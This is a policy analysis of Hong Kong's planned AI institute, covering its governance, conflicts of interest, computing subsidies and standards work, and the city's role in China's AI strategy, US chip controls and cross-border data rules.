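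Harry Shum, the chairman, is a computer scientist who spent nearly 24 years at Microsoft and is now an adjunct professor at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. At least six other members also come from universities:

- Guo Yike, from the same university as Shum
- Ma Yi, from the University of Hong Kong
- William Wong, from the Chinese University of Hong Kong
- Yang Hongxia, from the Hong Kong Polytechnic University
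- Joe Qin, from Lingnan University
- Ma Weiying, from Tsinghua University in Beijing

The deputy chairman, Hendrick Sin, co-founded the mobile games company CMGE. Li and Lo noted in *AI committee can help Hong Kong start-ups 'tackle legal, geopolitical hurdles'* that Wong is also a lawmaker. He therefore belongs to the legislature that monitors the Institute's spending.

The board approves major research, joint projects and funding programmes. It also endorses the annual plan, budget and performance indicators, approves the audited accounts, and sets rules for purchasing, risk management and cybersecurity.

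The board is well qualified, but its members' other posts create conflicts of interest. The Institute will fund research at local universities, and five of those universities have people on the board, which approves the funding programmes. Guo also leads HKGAI, the public laboratory whose equipment the Institute expects to use. These overlaps are hard to avoid in a small city with few senior AI researchers, so it is important that members leave the room when the board discusses their own institutions and that the Institute publishes its reasons for large grants.

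The government controls the Institute's public funding through the Digital Policy Office, which decides each year how much to release based on the plan and budget that the board has endorsed. The Institute must report its results and finances to the office annually. The Commissioner for Digital Policy, who runs the office, also sits on the Institute's board. This gives the commissioner a detailed view of the Institute, but it also means that the official who checks its performance shares responsibility for its decisions. LegCo and the government's auditors could judge it more independently.

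### Standards, advice and safety testing

The Institute will advise on "the governance framework and regulatory regime for AI development", according to *Driving AI industrialisation, health tech* (2026), a government summary of the February 2026 Budget. Its advice can reach the Financial Secretary directly because, as the Hong Kong government announced, the Institute's chairman automatically has a seat on Chan's AI+ committee.

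Legislators asked for industry standards that would be recognised internationally and also serve the interests of China and Hong Kong, according to the Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Background brief on the development of the artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2026). Officials replied that they would use the Institute to promote a governance framework and standards in line with international practice. They mentioned guidelines, laws and the alignment of standards as ways to address the risks of generative AI. The power to make binding rules remains with the government and the Legislative Council.

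The Institute's work on safety is less definite. In the July 2025 paper, officials wrote that it "may" set up a platform where companies could train and test AI models under secure, standard conditions. It may also assess whether a company's AI product meets safety and ethical standards, and advise firms on data and legal compliance. Wong told legislators in September that it might also run cybersecurity trials for private companies.

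With these services, a bank could learn before launch that its chatbot reveals customers' details, and a hospital could check whether a diagnostic model works as well for its own patients as for those in the training data. But the official plans do not commit the Institute to research on the safety of advanced AI, such as whether a model can help make a biological weapon or will try to escape human control. They also do not require any company to submit a product for testing.

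If the Institute begins testing, its commercial work could create another conflict. It might advise the government on a standard, charge a company for help meeting it, and then assess the company's product. Financial auditors face similar pressures when they sell consulting to the companies they audit. The Institute could reduce the risk by separating its testing staff from its consultants and publishing its methods.

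### The extra HK$1 billion for computing

In his September 2026 address, Lee added HK$1 billion to the AI Subsidy Scheme, which pays for computing time at Cyberport. According to Hong Kong's Information Services Department, the acting Commissioner for Digital Policy said the money would support the Institute by providing advanced computing power for frontier research.

This money is separate from the HK$1 billion that legislators approved in 2025 for the Institute's staff, research and running costs. It goes into a scheme that other institutions can also use, raising the scheme's total to HK$4 billion, so it does not double the Institute's own budget.

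By June 2026, with 16 months of the three-year scheme left, officials had approved subsidies worth less than half of its original HK$3 billion. These came to nearly HK$1.4 billion for more than 30 projects, an average of about HK$45 million each, covering language models, medical AI, new materials and synthetic biology. The most likely reason for the increase is therefore that officials expect the Institute to need much more computing than the scheme's existing users do.

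Some legislators had worried that Cyberport's machines would not meet demand in the coming years. Officials answered that the centre had reached 3,000 PFLOPS and that this should be enough in the short to medium term. A subsidy makes computing cheaper but does not add machines. If the centre reaches full capacity, the Institute's projects will compete with those of universities and start-ups for computing time.

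The Institute will also have less than a year to apply unless the government extends the scheme, which is due to end in October 2027. In June, before Lee announced the increase, officials said they would review how well the scheme had worked before deciding on its future.

### Public finances and overlap

The government founded the Institute while running large deficits. The Hong Kong Government's *2025-26 財政預算*, published with the Budget that announced the Institute, put the deficit at HK$87.2 billion for 2024-25 and forecast another HK$67 billion for 2025-26, even after counting money raised from bonds. In The Standard's *Data hub goal for AI institute*, Sun acknowledged "severe challenges in public finances" but argued that spending on AI was part of the government's responsibility for future development.

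The Institute's average cost of HK$200 million a year is about 0.02% of the HK$822 billion that the government planned to spend in 2025-26, so cancelling it would have done almost nothing to reduce the deficit. The better test of the spending is whether the same money would have achieved more as grants to existing laboratories.

In discussions of AI policy, legislators pointed out that many universities and research institutions already worked on AI, so the Institute should also coordinate who does what and combine resources. The government replied that the Institute's role as a leading institution would differ from that of the others, and that it would connect researchers with industry.

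The reply describes what officials want the Institute to be but does not explain how it will persuade others to follow its lead. The InnoHK laboratories for AI and robotics had about 1,200 staff by mid-2026, whereas the Institute plans to have about a dozen researchers and has no authority over the universities. Its influence will come mainly from grants, access to computing and its advice to other public funders. The Institute could reduce duplication if those funders take its advice, but otherwise it will be one more organisation competing for the same researchers and projects.

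The Institute's relationship with HKGAI will be an early test. In February 2025 Sun said that the government would build the Institute on HKGAI and gradually merge the laboratory into it. By July the official plan was looser. The Institute would use HKGAI's computing facilities and could work with it as a partner. In June 2026 officials still listed HKGAI among the InnoHK laboratories. Choi told Liu that the Institute's priorities would include fitting a locally developed language model into a broader strategy. A merger would put that model and its development funding under one board. If the two bodies stayed separate, they would need a clear agreement on which of them builds the next version.

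## Hong Kong's role in China's AI strategy and the Global AI Governance Initiative

Hong Kong's officials describe the city's AI programme as part of a national effort. According to the Hong Kong government, Sun Dong told a technology forum in September 2026 that the city was joining the national "AI+" programme "at full steam". In its own plans, Beijing asks little of Hong Kong on AI specifically. It mainly wants the city to be an international innovation centre that attracts foreign talent, and has left Lee's government to decide what that means for AI.

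### What the national plans ask of Hong Kong

China's 14th Five-Year Plan, which set the state's economic priorities for 2021 to 2025, put AI first on a national list of frontier technologies but did not mention it in the passage on Hong Kong. In that passage, Beijing supported the city as an international innovation and technology centre, alongside its older roles in finance, shipping and trade. The plan also included Hetao, an area on both sides of the river between Hong Kong and Shenzhen, in the Greater Bay Area's innovation network.

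President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, at a forum in Beijing on the Belt and Road, China's programme of trade and infrastructure abroad. The Initiative is a short statement of principles for all governments, with no targets or penalties. The text in UNCTAD's *Contribution by China to the CSTD 2025-2026 priority theme* (2025), which China sent to a United Nations (UN) commission, urges countries to give development and security equal weight and to build rules for AI through dialogue. Many governments would accept its technical principles, which are that developers should keep AI under human control and protect personal data, and that governments should test AI systems according to their level of risk.

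The political principles are more distinctive. China wants every country to have an equal right to develop AI, whatever its size or social system, and wants companies that supply AI to other countries to respect those countries' sovereignty and laws. It opposes exclusive groups and unilateral measures that obstruct other countries' AI development, almost certainly a reference to US export controls. It also wants discussions at the UN about an international body to govern AI, with a stronger voice for developing countries. The Initiative does not give Hong Kong a specific task.

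"AI+" began as a phrase in the central government's work report of March 2024. That November, Hong Kong's legislators passed a motion on an "AI Plus" strategy, according to the Legislative Council's *Motion on "Formulating an AI Plus strategy" Progress Report*. William Wong, who now sits on the Institute's board, proposed the motion. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, turned the phrase into a programme for mainland provinces and ministries, covering science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international co-operation. It set adoption targets for AI devices and agents of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Three weeks later Lee announced his own AI+ policy, which had no comparable adoption target.

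In the 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, Hong Kong's role is again mostly in innovation generally. The Communist Party's recommendations for the plan supported the city as an innovation centre and a hub for highly skilled people, as Lee noted in January 2026. The final plan, which the national legislature approved in March, has a section on Hong Kong and Macao. According to HKTDC's *China's Five-Year Plan bolsters Hong Kong's tech ambitions*, it supports faster development of the Northern Metropolis, a border district that covers about a third of Hong Kong's land. The city's main AI sites, Sandy Ridge and the Hong Kong side of Hetao, are both in that district, so Beijing's support for it also helps them.

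Paul Chan responded within days. He said Hong Kong would support the national plan through "AI+" and "Finance+", according to Chen of the South China Morning Post.

### Hong Kong's first Five-Year Plan

In February 2026 Chan announced that Lee would lead a task force to write Hong Kong's first five-year plan and align the city with the national plan, according to *HK to align with 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). Lee published the city's plan on 16 September, shortly before he gave his Policy Address. Xinhua's *2026 policy address sets out action agenda for Hong Kong's 5-year plan* (2026) reported that he described the plan as the blueprint and the address as the "action agenda" for carrying it out.

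The plan is a notable change for a city whose governments long took pride in leaving the economy to the market. In the opening chapter, the government argues that AI and other new technologies require Hong Kong to change its way of thinking. It wants the city to learn from the mainland's experience of long-term planning and from other large economies.

Most of the AI measures were already familiar. According to Lee's summary in Yicai's *人工智能将作为香港未来发展的重要产业* (2026), AI is to be an important industry, and the measures include the Sandy Ridge site, a review of the law, help for small firms and better public understanding of AI. Lee also promised to develop data resources with the mainland. The plan also commits Hong Kong to align with national science strategies, including the one for AI, and to attract and support companies in those fields, according to China Daily's *HKSAR touts natl, global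 opportunities* (2026).

The plan has 105 indicators. One is for tourism to add HK$126 billion to the economy by 2030, a rise of about 40% to 50%, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Lee's summary of the AI measures has no comparable figure for AI. The closest is the 3% goal for innovation spending, which covers every technology and has a deadline after the plan ends.

Two months before publication, speakers at a South China Morning Post conference had urged the government not to make its AI plan too broad and to build on the city's strengths in urban development, healthcare and finance (Lam, 2026, *Hong Kong should build AI plan around 'competitive' strengths, experts say*). The government followed only part of this advice. Its strategy for AI in industry will start with life and health technology and embodied AI, but Lee also wants AI to spread through every industry.

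### Support for the Global AI Governance Initiative

Sun made the clearest commitment to the Initiative on 4 November 2026, at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, in eastern China. According to Sina News (2026), he said Hong Kong would respond actively to the Initiative by hosting a large international AI conference and promoting open source and co-operation. He also said the government and the Institute would jointly publish the safety guidelines for AI agents due in 2027. The report gives no date or budget for the planned AI conference.

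Lee did not mention the Initiative in three speeches on AI to international audiences earlier in the year. Sun did not mention it either in his *Keynote speech by SITI at Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation High-Level Forum on AI*, given in Chengdu in July. He described Hong Kong's ethical framework, its generative AI guideline and its review of the law, and offered to share the city's experience. These measures closely fit the Initiative's technical principles, but Hong Kong might well have adopted them without it.

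Hong Kong has limited room to act in AI diplomacy. Beijing handles its foreign affairs, so the city cannot negotiate an AI treaty at the UN for itself. But it belongs to APEC as "Hong Kong, China", and its officials can present the city's own rules there. China's main venue for AI diplomacy is Shanghai, which hosts the annual World AI Conference. In July 2025, China proposed a world organisation for AI co-operation, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters.

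Hong Kong has nonetheless hosted international meetings. On 16 January 2026 it held the WAIC UP! Global Summit, an offshoot of the Shanghai conference, for the first time. Wang (2026), in *John Lee outlines AI strategy at inaugural WAIC Up summit*, described a one-day event of speeches and panel discussions at the Science Park. In April the city hosted the Asia-Pacific summit of the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation, for the second year running. Lee (2026), in *Speech by CE at World Internet Conference Asia-Pacific Summit*, said that more than 1,000 people from about 50 countries and regions took part. China Daily (2026) reported that one of the six panels was about AI governance.

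These meetings show that Hong Kong can bring people together. The April summit also gave Beijing an international audience. The head of China's internet regulator attended, and the theme included a "community with a shared future in cyberspace", a Chinese diplomatic phrase that closely resembles the aim stated at the end of the Initiative's preamble. A technical standard or an agreement between regulators that came out of such a meeting would be better evidence of Hong Kong's influence.

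A planned UN centre could have a more lasting effect. Lee said in his 2026 address that the UN Industrial Development Organization would open a centre for advanced manufacturing in Hong Kong, the first of its kind in the Asia-Pacific region. According to Hong Kong's Information Services Department, the centre will work on AI in manufacturing, robotics, new energy and industrial design, and the government hopes to open it in the second quarter of 2027. Its tasks include providing training and aligning mainland standards with foreign ones. This work would help companies that sell machines in several countries, but it has more to do with trade than with the risks of AI.

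The Institute is also due to work on standards. Cheung (2026), in *Speech by the Acting Commissioner for Digital Policy, Mr Daniel Cheung*, said it would draw on both a Chinese national standard for AI services and ISO 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. If one assessment in Hong Kong could satisfy customers on both sides of the border, it would be more valuable than hosting another summit.

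### How the "super connector" is supposed to work

Officials often call Hong Kong a "super connector" between the mainland and the rest of the world because it has separate legal and financial systems, which keep it outside the mainland's capital controls. A mainland company can raise money there and spend it abroad more easily than it could from Beijing. A foreign company can work under common law a short train ride from Shenzhen's factories.

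Lee now puts more weight on helping mainland firms expand abroad. In his 2025 address he said this would bring Hong Kong new opportunities, whereas the city had previously concentrated on attracting companies. The government's investment company had invested in more than 200 projects by September 2026. Of the companies involved, 11 had listed in Hong Kong and more than 30 others had applied or planned to apply that year, according to 金融界's *香港特区行政长官发表《2026年施政报告》* (2026). About 70% of the companies were doing business abroad or preparing to. These figures include health and energy companies as well as AI firms, and some would have expanded abroad anyway.

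Mainland robot makers can also get technical help. In October 2026 the government-backed Hong Kong Productivity Council opened a centre where developers train humanoid robots in simulations of real tasks from different countries. People's Daily Online's *Hong Kong sets up facility to promote industrial use of embodied AI* (2026) listed factories, warehouses, shops and public services among the intended uses. A developer could use the centre to check whether its robot can do common tasks in another country before paying to ship it there.

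The evidence for the inward route is harder to interpret. Lee (2026) said in *Speech by CE at South China Morning Post China Conference 2026* that, by July 2026, 124 companies that the government considers strategic had settled in Hong Kong, with plans to invest about HK$73 billion and create 25,000 jobs. Those totals exceed his 2022 target of 100 companies and HK$10 billion within five years, although most of the investment is still only planned. The government's investment promotion agency also helped 560 companies to set up or expand in 2025, 4% more than the year before. But Lee counted mainland and overseas companies together, so the figure does not show how many foreign firms use Hong Kong to reach the mainland.

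### Data and the Hetao zone

AI companies also need data, and the mainland treats data sent to Hong Kong as leaving its borders. After the 2023 memorandum, the two sides introduced a standard contract for sending personal information between Hong Kong and the nine mainland cities of the Greater Bay Area. For example, a hospital in Shenzhen and a laboratory in Hong Kong can sign the contract and file it with regulators, which is simpler than the usual mainland procedure for sending data abroad. Companies in all industries have been able to use the contract since November 2024.

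They have done so slowly, with about 150 filings for data coming into Hong Kong by April 2026, or five or six a month since the contract's introduction. The contract also forbids the recipient to pass the data outside the Greater Bay Area. A foreign company could therefore analyse mainland records in Hong Kong but could not send them to its headquarters in London, which makes the arrangement much less useful for global research.

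The Hong Kong side of Hetao opened in December 2025 and had more than 70 tenants by April 2026, in fields including AI, health technology and new energy. Lee said in his *Speech by CE at 2026 WAIC UP! Global Summit* (2026) that freer movement of people, data and capital there would let AI projects move quickly from research in Hong Kong to large-scale use. The two governments are also working on rules that would let biological samples cross the border.

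This could let a medical AI company train a model on records from far more patients than Hong Kong has. But in May 2026, eight months after Lee promised to let mainland data into the park for research, Cheung still described the mechanism as something to establish early. Until it exists, Hetao's main advantages are its land and its location.

### A robot maker's route through Hong Kong

Yunji Technology, a Beijing company founded in 2014, makes service robots that carry deliveries along hotel corridors. It opened its international headquarters in Hong Kong in October 2024 and listed on the city's stock exchange a year later. Hotels, hospitals, factories and homes for older people in Hong Kong now use its robots. The company also has a laboratory with the Hong Kong Polytechnic University to study how robots can help in hotels.

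In China Daily's *Hong Kong banking on AI, robotics acumen* (2026), Xie Yunpeng, Yunji's chief development officer, said the company made Hong Kong its first stop outside the mainland because some of the city's service patterns and customer habits resemble those in Southeast Asia, Japan and the Middle East. A successful trial in Hong Kong therefore helps persuade buyers in those markets. He said Yunji relied on Beijing for engineering and on Hong Kong for hotel management research and an international setting. He added that the city's financial sector could support further research and wider use of the robots, and that Yunji hoped to build ties with regional conglomerates and family-run offices.

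Yunji is good evidence that the outward route exists, since its listing and university laboratory are easy to verify. It is weaker evidence that the route leads to foreign sales, because Xie gave no figures for them. Nothing he described relied on the data contract or Hetao. The case supports the older part of the super connector claim, about finance and international business, more than the newer part, about AI research.

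### US chips and American models

The super connector claim depends on other governments treating Hong Kong differently from the mainland. The United States stopped doing so for exports in December 2020, after Beijing imposed a national security law on the city. A company that needs a US licence to send an advanced AI chip to Shenzhen therefore also needs one to send it to Hong Kong. In January 2026 US officials began to consider licences for some of these chips, including Nvidia's H200, case by case, but a Hong Kong buyer has no advantage over a mainland one.

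The Hong Kong government says it enforces UN sanctions but not those that single countries impose. This does not help a data centre whose supplier must obey US law. Sun's practical answer is closer co-operation with the mainland. He said in Shanghai in July 2026 that Sandy Ridge would complement the mainland's computing clusters and industries, according to the Innovation, Technology and Industry Bureau's *SITI attends 2026 World AI Conference* (2026). Such co-operation could give Hong Kong enough computing power, but it would make the city more dependent on the chips the mainland uses.

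Several American companies have kept their models out of Hong Kong by choice. Google left the city out when it opened its Bard chatbot to more than 180 countries and territories in 2023. In July 2024 OpenAI began blocking software developers in places it did not support, including Hong Kong. Anthropic did not offer its models there either, and in September 2025 it also barred companies whose majority owners come from unsupported places, wherever those companies operate. A mainland firm that expands abroad through Hong Kong could therefore be unable to use Anthropic's models at its foreign offices.

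Some users found other ways to get access. In 2023, for example, the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology gave its staff and students access to OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud service. The government has responded by funding a local alternative from HKGAI, which built its first model on one from the Chinese company DeepSeek. This may be good enough for everyday work, but a foreign researcher who moves to Hong Kong may lose direct access to the tools that colleagues in Singapore or London use, and a local chatbot does not fully replace those tools.

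### China's own export controls

Mainland restrictions could also affect the connection. On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft would apply to companies that deploy a restricted model overseas, but not to foreign customers who use it through a website, app or API.

Chinese export rules normally treat Hong Kong as a destination outside the mainland. If the final rules do the same, a mainland laboratory might need permission to install a restricted model on servers at Sandy Ridge, while a Hong Kong firm could still use that model over the internet. The commerce ministry says most AI technology will remain freely exportable, and the draft rules exempt technology that is already public. An exemption for Hetao or for Hong Kong as a whole would make the city much more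 attractive to mainland developers.

### Autonomy and talent

Hong Kong also has to persuade researchers to come. After the 2026 address, the legislator Lawrence Tang Fei questioned the government's plan to attract AI specialists. Lee replied that talent follows opportunity, and that few places could offer both national and global opportunities. He added that security and stability under "one country, two systems" made the city more attractive. In the first half of 2027, the government plans to add AI jobs to its Talent List, which now names 60 professions in short supply.

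Some evidence supports Lee. He said in his 2025 address that Hong Kong had risen 12 places in two years to fourth in a world ranking of talent competitiveness. The ranking covers the whole workforce, though, and leading AI researchers can choose among the world's best laboratories.

Others see the security laws as a reason to stay away. In 2024 Human Rights Watch and the Hong Kong Democracy Council, a US-based advocacy group, published interviews with academics and students who described widespread self-censorship at the city's universities since the national security law. The Hong Kong government rejected the findings and said the law protects academic freedom. The pressure the interviewees described falls mainly on research about Chinese and Hong Kong politics, so robotics engineers may hardly notice it. Researchers who study AI censorship, surveillance or political disinformation have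 more reason to worry, and Hong Kong will need their expertise if it wants a serious part in governing AI.
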